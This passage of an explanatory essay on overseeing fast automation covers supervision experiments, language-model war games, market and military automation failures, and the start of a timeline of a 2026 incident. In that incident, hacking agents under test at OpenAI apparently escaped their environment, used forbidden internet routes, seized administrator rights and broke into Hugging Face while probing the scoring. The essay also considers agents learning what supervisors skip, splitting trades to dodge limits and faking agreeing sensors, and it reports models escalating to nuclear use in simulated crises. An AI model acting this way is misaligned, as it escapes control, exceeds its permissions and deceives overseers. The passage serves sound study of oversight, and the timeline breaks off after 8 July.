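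In response to the comparison with search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are changing. Others object that oversight will matter less as agents become more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no agent will be perfect, which is true but doesn't fully answer the objection. If an agent makes 10 serious errors in every 1,000 actions and its supervisor misses 40% of them, four get through. If a better agent makes only one serious error per 1,000 actions, fewer than one gets through on average even if the supervisor becomes so inattentive that she misses 80%, so the system is safer despite her decline. Her inattention becomes dangerous if the remaining errors are much more harmful, or if the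 agent is deliberately causing harm and has learned what she doesn't check.

### Better screens, training and fewer questions

Better design should help if people have too much to read and too many questions to answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that browses the web. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent tasks such as calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The person and agent together got the aquarium task wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The screen listed every step the agent took, which was so much to read that people missed small errors that changed the answer.

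After a second study comparing ways of summarising the work, the researchers built a new screen that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Another 12 people tried it and found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A study of 12 people can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but its results are a reason not to judge an interface by how quickly or comfortably people use it.

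*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on web pages designed to manipulate users into unwanted choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. They also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent was doing things.

Participants in the Python experiment saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three. They fixed 28% of silent errors before this feedback and 51% afterwards. That is a large improvement for a few minutes' work, but some of it may have come from practice, because there was no group without feedback. Participants' confidence also matched their results no better than before. Airlines use a slower kind of training. The Straits Times notes that pilots train on the ways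 automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills.

Many users prefer to be asked fewer questions. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred an agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected came up. Yan's experiment suggests that asking fewer questions can save effort without much loss, since people who answered ten questions chosen by an AI model blocked almost as many unrequested actions as people who answered 18. However, having fewer questions didn't make people noticeably better at answering them.

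Mitchell and colleagues propose many other remedies, including making people record their own view before they see the agent's, rotating supervisors, and planting errors to see whether anyone catches them. Several of these come from research on older decision aids, where making people think first can reduce their reliance on wrong advice, though users tend to like such systems less. A company that adopts these remedies will probably have to accept slower work and some complaints, which is hard to ask of people who bought an agent to save time.

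### What these experiments can't show about catastrophes

Laboratory tasks contain far more failures than ordinary work. In the Python experiment, the agent's code was wrong in four of six tasks, and in Yan's simulated day, seven of 18 actions were out of bounds. Rare problems are harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A supervisor whose agent does something dangerous once a year may perform considerably worse than people did in the laboratory. Planted errors might help partly because they make real ones feel less rare.

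It also takes only one miss to cause a catastrophe. If a supervisor independently catches each dangerous action with probability *c*, the chance of catching all *n* of them is *c*ⁿ. At a catch rate of 99%, far better than any group of reviewers managed in the agent experiments, the chance of catching all of 100 dangerous actions is about 37%. Demonstrating a very low miss rate takes very large experiments. To be 95% confident that supervisors miss fewer than one dangerous action in 1,000, researchers would need to see them catch about 3,000 in a row.

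Real danger might make people more careful than paid testers are. It might also make them freeze, or hesitate to shut down an expensive system when they only suspect a problem. Most of these experiments on agents also test one person alone, while a company or a power station has colleagues, alarms and backups that can catch one supervisor's mistake. On the other hand, researchers planted the errors in the Python experiment, and those errors stayed where they were. An agent trying to get a harmful request approved could wait until its supervisor had approved 50 harmless ones.

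## War games and simulated crises

Most experiments on supervision put one person in charge of one machine. In a military crisis, two governments would each supervise fast machines that react to the other side's machines, and anything one government did to act sooner would leave the other less time to understand what was happening. Researchers can't test this with real armies, so they use games and simulations.

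### How a flash war would work

Scharre compares the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and drive prices down before any trader can step in. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he asked whether there could be a "flash war", in which military systems escalate in ways that people struggle to control. In Foreign Policy (2018), he points out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when a price moves too quickly. An exchange can impose circuit breakers because it has authority over every trader, but nobody has that authority over two hostile armies.

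The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined the idea in *When Speed Kills* (2019) and again in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Armed forces want to operate at machine speed so that they can act before an opponent has finished deciding. The opponent then has less time to interpret each move and more reason to let machines decide. Each side may come to fear losing a conventional war before its leaders can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. To guard against that, a government might plan to launch as soon as sensors report an attack, or authorise commanders in advance to launch on their own. Both policies leave less time to discover a false alarm. Horowitz notes that governments act on how fast they believe war has become, so the fear could do harm even if the machines were slower than people thought.

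Fast systems can also misinterpret each other's actions. In *The Politics of Speed* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University gives an example in which one country's system estimates a 70% chance of aggression and adopts a defensive posture. The other country's system treats this as a sign of an imminent attack and responds. The crisis escalates, although neither side had planned to attack.

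An example with invented numbers separates how strongly the two sides react from how quickly they do. A false alarm raises one side's alert level by one point. The other side replies with a rise *k* times as large, the first side answers that with a rise *k* times as large again, and so on. If each reply takes *t* hours and the leaders need *L* hours to step in, then by the time they do

size of the latest reply = *k*^(*L*/*t*)

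The table shows the result if the leaders need two hours.

| Strength of each reply | One reply an hour | One reply every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% weaker than the last | 0.64 | 0.005 |
| 20% stronger than the last | 1.44 | 79 |

If each side replies a little more weakly than it was provoked, the dispute ends sooner with faster machines. If each replies a little more strongly, the dispute is only slightly worse by the time leaders of the slow countries look at it, but it is a disaster by the time leaders of the fast countries do. Speed is dangerous in this example only when both sides already tend to overreact, so speed and the tendency to overreact each require their own evidence.

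### How speed could give leaders more time

Horowitz also sets out the opposing case, that software that recognises a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to consider their reply. If confirming a warning takes one minute instead of ten, they gain nine minutes, provided the enemy hasn't used its own speed to shorten the time available.

Leaders also have to trust the software the right amount. Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first and then, perhaps after some accidents, too little. An officer might accept a false warning from the machine in the first period and, in the second, ignore the machine when it correctly identifies a warning as false. The extra minutes become fully useful only when experience has brought trust into line with the software's performance.

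Some countries may not need those minutes, because their nuclear forces would survive a first attack and their leaders could wait, check what has happened and still retaliate. Horowitz argues that the more confidence governments have in this "second-strike capability", the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than the United States.

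AI could weaken that confidence by helping an enemy track mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts this will be easy, because a launcher may move between the order to strike and the weapon's arrival, and tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors. But a government might feel less secure long before an enemy could destroy its forces.

Horowitz also argues that armed forces want weapons that work, leaders dislike having their choices restricted, and war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. These are good reasons to doubt that many governments would let a machine launch nuclear weapons. They are less reassuring about drones and cyber defences, where mistakes seem tolerable and waiting for a person to decide seems risky.

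Ships and troops move no faster when a computer gives the orders, so a flash war would mostly involve computer networks and weapons already within range. It could still start a slower war. If a few seconds of cyberattacks damaged a system that carried both conventional and nuclear orders, the side that was attacked might think a nuclear strike was coming.

Many researchers expect the worse outcome. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an argument that AI would cause flash wars and destabilise relations in several other ways. Horowitz thinks both arguments are logical and that there isn't enough evidence from real forces to choose between them.

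### RAND's game

The American research organisation RAND tested the idea with human players in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players fought a simulated conventional conflict with AI and autonomous systems. They could choose how much autonomy to give these systems, and they used that choice to show resolve and commitment.

Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues at RAND reported that the speed of the autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation". They recommended that planners study how new systems might escalate a conflict before using them in one.

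The players' use of the settings is at least as interesting as the escalation, because letting a weapon act by itself can be a threat, much like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Governments might therefore delegate to machines to look determined, even when they don't need a faster reply.

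RAND ran only one game, with no slower version for comparison, so it couldn't determine how much of the escalation came from speed. Wong and her colleagues named other possible causes, including people's inexperience with such systems and differences between machine decisions and human understanding. They also thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm things down. Missing such an attempt would be dangerous even if the machine responded slowly.

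*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate RAND project in which researchers adapted a commercial tabletop game to include both remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. This is closer to a comparison of human and machine control, but the project studied how well the vehicles would fight in a small battle, and the game did not simulate a crisis that politicians could lose control of.

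### Language models as players

Language models let researchers simulate a crisis many times without assembling officials. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games where a single model controlled all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They ran ten games per model from each of three starting points, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Models tended to escalate even from a peaceful start, sometimes suddenly, though nuclear attacks were rare. Because no people played the same game, the study couldn't show whether people would have escalated less.

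Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in the same year by giving the same scenario to language models and to 214 national security experts working in teams. The teams advised the US president during a crisis with China over Taiwan. They first discussed how to use a new AI weapon. In the script, the president then ordered the weapon into fully automatic mode, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams then recommended a response, with options that included holding the status quo, calling up reserves and invading.

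In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Lamparth and colleagues more cautiously reported considerable overall agreement between models and people, with clear differences on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor stand-ins for people with strong views.

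The misfire resembles the accident that could start a flash war. But the script included it in every game, and the players then had time to discuss what to do.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

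On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres. All-out conventional war was 100 and a limited nuclear strike was 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. At nuclear levels, the chosen action also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more severe one.

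Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing lesser nuclear actions. When one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing.

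The rules partly explain this. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore usually meant losing territory, and the score did not account for the people living there. In one scenario, the models also read that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

But the models responded to the rules differently. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini reached a threat against major cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. So *k* in the earlier example depends on the model, and for GPT-5.2 it also depended on the circumstances.

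Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's typical peak on the escalation scale was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was about 850 in both. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with a deadline. If those six wins had fallen at random among these 12 games, the chance of all four open-ended games being losses would be about 3%. That is suggestive, but a study that makes this many comparisons will probably find a few striking ones by luck.

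The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended games. They included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, while the open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

A deadline counted in turns limits how many moves a model can make, but it doesn't measure speed. A model with 12 turns could think for as long on each one as a model with 40. Across the tournament, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 1,200 words per decision. In the deadline games, whoever held more territory on the last turn won, so a losing player had good reason to gamble near the end, whether a turn represented a second or a month.

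The results are still relevant to one step in Horowitz's argument, that leaders escalate because they expect to lose the chance to act later. GPT-5.2 seems to have escalated for a similar reason. If a government used it as an adviser and told it that time was running out, its earlier restraint would poorly predict its advice.

Payne's games also show that players can misread each other without being rushed. In one game, Claude was close to winning with one turn left after the current one. It thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening because an earlier nuclear threat had come to nothing. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's major cities and won. Claude had considered that desperation might push its opponent further, but predicted a milder move.

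### More aggressive or just faster

These studies provide some evidence that machines escalate more than people do, but very little that speed causes escalation. Reports on the studies often treat the two claims as one.

| Study | Who made the decisions | What differed between games or players |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | People using autonomous systems | Autonomy settings, chosen by the players |
| Tarraf and colleagues | People using simulated vehicles | Remote or autonomous control |
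| Rivera and colleagues | Language models | Model and starting situation |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Experts or language models | Decision-maker, weapon accuracy, crew training, China's response |
| Payne | Language models | Model, scenario and number of turns |

None of these studies changed the machines' speed while keeping everything else the same. RAND's comes closest to observing the effects of speed, but it has only one game and no comparison. Of the studies in the table, only Lamparth and colleagues gave people and language models the same crisis, and they found a difference in aggression that depended on the model and the action. Payne and Rivera measured how readily models escalate but did not compare them with people.

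A later experiment, which doesn't replicate Payne's tournament, shows how researchers could isolate the effect of speed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives every model the same history of nine increasingly hostile rounds and asks for one decision in the tenth, on a scale from diplomacy to nuclear launch. Only the language of the prompt changes. Since the model can't affect the earlier rounds, a difference in its final choice can't come from them. To test speed, researchers could use the same method and change only the time before the opponent's next move.

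That would test how a model responds to time pressure. Testing the whole flash-war mechanism would also require two sides that reply to each other and human leaders who take a realistic amount of time to step in. Researchers could run the same crisis with the same models, once with a reply every five minutes and once with a reply every six hours. If the fast version escalated further before the leaders stopped it, speed would be the likely cause.

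The right government policy depends on whether the danger comes from a model's judgment or from the speed of the exchange. If a model recommends nuclear strikes too readily, slowing it down only gives people longer to reject bad advice. But if two reasonably cautious systems escalate because they exchange 24 replies before anyone checks them, a compulsory pause after the third reply might be enough.

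### What a game leaves out

Players in a war game know that nobody will die. Some probably become bolder, perhaps to win or to see what happens, while others behave as they think a responsible official should. It isn't clear how a language model interprets the situation. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. His games can't distinguish between these explanations.

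*Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know. We Should Find Out.* (League and Dawson, 2026) examines the same problem, using a game in which AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Escalation could come from the model, the prompt or the rules, and a dramatic result from one game isn't enough to tell which.

Small samples make rare events especially hard to judge. Claude never chose all-out nuclear war in its 14 games, but a model with a 20% chance of choosing it in each game would still have about a 4% chance of never doing so in 14 independent games. Running thousands of games would narrow the uncertainty about a model's behaviour under one set of rules, but it wouldn't show whether those rules resemble a real crisis.

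Even without supplying probabilities, games can reveal that two sides understand a warning differently, or that a player who has switched on an autonomous system as a threat has no good way to explain that it is now off. Planners can look for such problems in their own arrangements. But the players in these games chose from prewritten options, and in Payne's tournament every turn lasted until both sides had finished thinking, whereas a real opponent with faster machines wouldn't wait.

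## The record of earlier fast automation in markets, air defence and nuclear warning

For decades, stock exchanges and armed forces have run machines that act faster than the people supervising them. When these machines failed, investigators often reconstructed events to the minute, and sometimes to the second. The people in charge stood to lose real money or lives, unlike players in a war game.

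### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main indices were already down more than 4% that day when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes.

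The regulators traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth $4.1 billion, and used a program set to sell 9% of the market's total volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling, and high-speed trading programs are among the buyers |
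| 2:41 | The high-speed programs start selling too, and the price falls steeply |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, while the price drops a further 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

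The high-speed programs raised the volume by passing contracts back and forth, which made the fund's program sell faster. E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times the average, according to CFTC staff figures reported by the futures industry association FIA. At that volume, a program set to sell 9% of the total sells ten times as fast as usual. The fund had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of this size, but this one took about 20 minutes.

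The pause came from an automatic rule at CME Group, the company that runs the futures exchange. CME Group (2010) said that the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the recovery. CME had an interest in saying so, but a committee advising both regulators also thought the pause had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that the committee also said five seconds might not be enough if a big news event were moving the market. CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal after the pause, though far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market. We can't know whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

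The pause also covered only the futures. Many firms' share-trading programs had stopped automatically when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check whether something was wrong. Each firm had good reason to do this, but together they removed many of the buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from their level a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

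Traders noticed the crash immediately but couldn't work out its cause in the four and a half minutes of steepest decline. If the pause did stop the crash, it did so before anyone understood what was happening. The regulators took almost five months to explain the crash, and their explanation is still disputed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports the opposing view of Nanex, a market data company, which blamed delayed price data and a flood of quotes. Nanex found that the fund's program had done most of its selling after the price began to recover.

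### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of the company's eight order-sending servers. The eighth still contained an old function called Power Peg, which no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded, so when customers' orders arrived, it kept sending out new orders for them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

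The first warning came at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent them 97 of these emails by 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts when trading opened, but the account combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen also lagged on busy days and didn't show the limits traders were supposed to respect. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers repeat the same error. Knight had no rules for when staff should disconnect a faulty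 system.

Knight therefore failed to notice the problem before the market opened, and then failed to understand it and decide what to do. The engineers could have disconnected the system without finding the fault. If the losses had grown evenly, doing so after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

Knight's account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the system from trading past it. Knight ended up with net positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it owned and shares it owed. If these built up evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a circuit breaker enforcing the limit could have stopped the system within the first second. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

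The SEC also observed that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. It wrote that speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A clerk making the same mistake by telephone would have bought only a few thousand extra shares before someone questioned the orders.

### Price jumps faster than human reactions

Knight's staff had most of an hour, but some market events end before a person can press a button. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, or at least 12 on an average trading day.

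Johnson and his colleagues found that the pattern of event sizes changed as durations fell below about a second. They interpreted this as the point where people stop taking part and machines alone set prices. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an earlier version of the work, notes for comparison that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

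They explained the change with a model in which *N* traders look at the last *m* price movements and choose among 2^(*m*+1) strategies. If 100 traders look back over nine movements, they have 1,024 strategies and seldom use the same one. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they look back over fewer movements. With three movements there are only 16 strategies, so about six traders share each one and buy or sell together. Typical price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders when many share each strategy, and roughly with its square root when few do.

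Other studies of similar events found more ordinary causes. Golub and his colleagues studied 5,140 events and found that 68% began with a type of order that trades on one exchange without searching the others for a better price. They blamed the rules that allow this, which protect only the best price on each exchange. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) found that in about 60% of events a single large order moved the price by at least 0.5%. A person can place such an order. The data gave times only to the nearest second, so the exact sequence is uncertain.

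The most recent of these studies points to a shortage of waiting orders. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in a slightly different selection of shares in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 happened on one day in January, mostly in American Airlines shares, when investors who had bet against certain companies rushed to buy their shares back. Many events happened around the opening and close of trading, when traders cancel orders and leave gaps between the remaining prices. A modest order can then make the price jump, whether a person or a program placed it.

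These studies make it doubtful that most price jumps come from machines reacting to one another. Human intervention is no easier when a person starts a jump by accident, because the jump can still end before anyone else responds. When the exchange operator BATS first offered its own shares to the public in 2012, the price fell from $15.25 to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds. BATS withdrew the shares later that day.

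Prices often recover, at least in part, which limits the damage. Braun and his colleagues found that about a quarter of events had almost fully reversed after a single trade, but around 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the change after 100 trades. Someone who sold at the bottom keeps the loss unless the exchange cancels the trade.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Nobody can undo a missile strike. The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In its automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it, so the crew is on the loop.

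In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. A UK Ministry of Defence inquiry published in 2004 found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's identification signal, probably because of an equipment fault. The battery also lacked the communication links that would have given its crew a wider picture of the sky.

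The crew noticed the Tornado and acted within the minute or so they had to decide, but they mistook it for a missile coming at them. Their training had focused on recognising threats, with little on false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the sequence. After the Tornado incident, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire by themselves. When a false missile track appeared on the screen, a commander ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The officers saw this as preparation that they could reverse. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, before the officers had finished deciding what to do.

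The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the Patriot was designed for, but in Iraq friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles.

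With so many friendly flights, even a rare error matters. If the system mistakes one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it reports about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms are false. The board recommended involving operators more and changing the software, displays and training to support this. Adding a person to approve each shot might not have helped much, because the Army had taught operators to trust the system, and people in laboratory experiments tend to trust machines even without such training.

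### Minutes to decide about nuclear war

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One launched from a submarine near the coast may arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, or less. Of those 30 minutes, sensors take about a minute to detect the launch, officers take several minutes to assess the warning and reach the president, and missile crews take a few more to carry out an order. By common estimates, this leaves the president ten minutes at most to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

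A government has these few minutes to launch its land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. If it trusts its second-strike capability, it does not have to launch in that time.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed it too. The US General Accounting Office (1981), in *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, traced the false alarm to test data that had entered the live warning computers.

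All the screens got their data from the same computers, so the officers didn't treat matching screens as confirmation. They contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected any missiles. The check took about six minutes. Meanwhile, fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, but all of them could land again.

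Invented numbers show how much a second source can add. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks but also gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, which updates odds in the light of new evidence,

odds after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack / chance of an alarm if there isn't)

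After one alarm, the odds of a real attack are about 0.000001 × 0.99/0.0001, or roughly 1 in 100. If a separate, equally reliable system also reports an attack, the probability rises to about 99%. If it detects nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000. The second system is this informative only if the two don't fail for the same reason; three screens connected to one faulty computer provide little more evidence than one screen.

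Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had decided this within about five minutes, before ground radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack.

No full official inquiry is public, so the story depends heavily on what Petrov later told journalists, including David Hoffman of *The Washington Post*. He said he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new satellite system. He also described his judgement as close to an even guess. The usual explanation for the alarm is sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

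Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it to others, who would have decided what to do. Nobody knows how they would have responded if he had called the alarm genuine, so the evidence doesn't show that he alone prevented a nuclear war. But by refusing to confirm the warning, he gave the leadership one less reason to act in the few minutes it had.

### Why some people had enough time

| Case | Time people had | Step that failed | What limited the harm |
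|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | About 4.5 minutes | Understanding | An automatic pause, probably, and cancelled trades |
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes before trading, 45 during it | Noticing, then understanding and deciding | Staff stopped the system |
| Ultrafast price jumps | Under 1.5 seconds | Every step | Prices that partly recovered |
| Tornado | About a minute | Understanding | Nothing |
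| F/A-18 | Very little | Deciding and acting | Nothing |
| NORAD, 1979 | Minutes | None | A check of separate sensors |
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Minutes | None | An officer's judgement |

Of these cases, only the price jumps happened too fast for anyone to respond. Knight's staff had more than two hours after the first email, yet the firm lost $460 million, while officers at NORAD needed about six minutes to reject a warning of nuclear war. The difference was mostly in how people had prepared. NORAD had separate sensors, a practised procedure and preparations that it could reverse, and Knight had none of these for its order system.

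Having little time to decide does more damage when waiting looks dangerous. Knight's managers risked losing some business if they disconnected the system, and the crew that shot down the Tornado thought they might die if they waited. Advice to take more time becomes useful if a crew has a second source to consult, or protection that lets it survive a mistake.

The two successes in the table call for caution because a false alarm that led to nuclear war would probably not have been followed by a careful inquiry. The available record therefore consists of alarms that people handled well enough. The market and Patriot cases have the opposite bias, since investigators seldom publish reports on days when nothing went wrong. Because the seven cases were picked for being well known, they can show how a response fails but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

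### From simple automation to AI that plans

None of these systems made plans. The fund's program sold 9% of the volume because it was set to, and Power Peg would have kept trading for as long as anyone would trade with it. A more capable system might have done better, because it could have checked whether its behaviour made sense and noticed that 212 orders didn't call for four million trades.

The evidence about people applies reasonably well to AI. Unread warnings, missing authority and mistaken changes to working servers are organisational problems, and they would slow the response to an AI system in the same way. If anything, engineers would take longer to understand what an AI system was doing, because with Power Peg they could at least read the code.

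The evidence about safeguards applies less well to AI systems that can plan. A limit of $2 million on one account would have stopped Knight's software, which had no information about the limit. A system that plans could spread the same trades over fifty accounts, each below its limit, if that helped it reach its goal. It might do this without being hostile, only because it had learned that crossing a limit interrupts its work.

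In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading systems could take similar positions and all sell at once under stress, much as the traders do in Johnson's model. It also warned that a system might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee had not observed either behaviour. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators for waiting to see what AI would do in finance and called for AI-specific stress tests.

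Checking a warning against a second source would also be less reliable. The radar stations could settle the question in 1979 because faults in separate systems seldom agree by accident, but a planning system with access to both sources could make them agree. Petrov's argument has the same weakness, because it relied on the false attack being implausible. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm, which showed only five missiles, and a system trying to convince him of an attack would have shown more.

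## AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, timed step by step

By the summer of 2026, AI agents were causing incidents that investigators could time to the minute. In the best documented case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its production systems, the computers that run its service.

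Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a much longer timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside view, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied the agents' behaviour but not how OpenAI handled its alerts, so what is known about the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI.

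In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on tasks like these began looking for ways to cheat. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

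### Warnings inside OpenAI

All times below are in Coordinated Universal Time, seven hours ahead of California in summer.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message on an improvised message board | No known alert |
| 26 May | Reached the internet by a forbidden route | Around this time, an internal OpenAI team saw board activity and forbidden internet access |
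| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over an internal software store | OpenAI got an alert, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI got a second alert, found the intrusion and took the store offline |
| 6–7 July | Failed in early attempts to get out again | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new board | No known alert |
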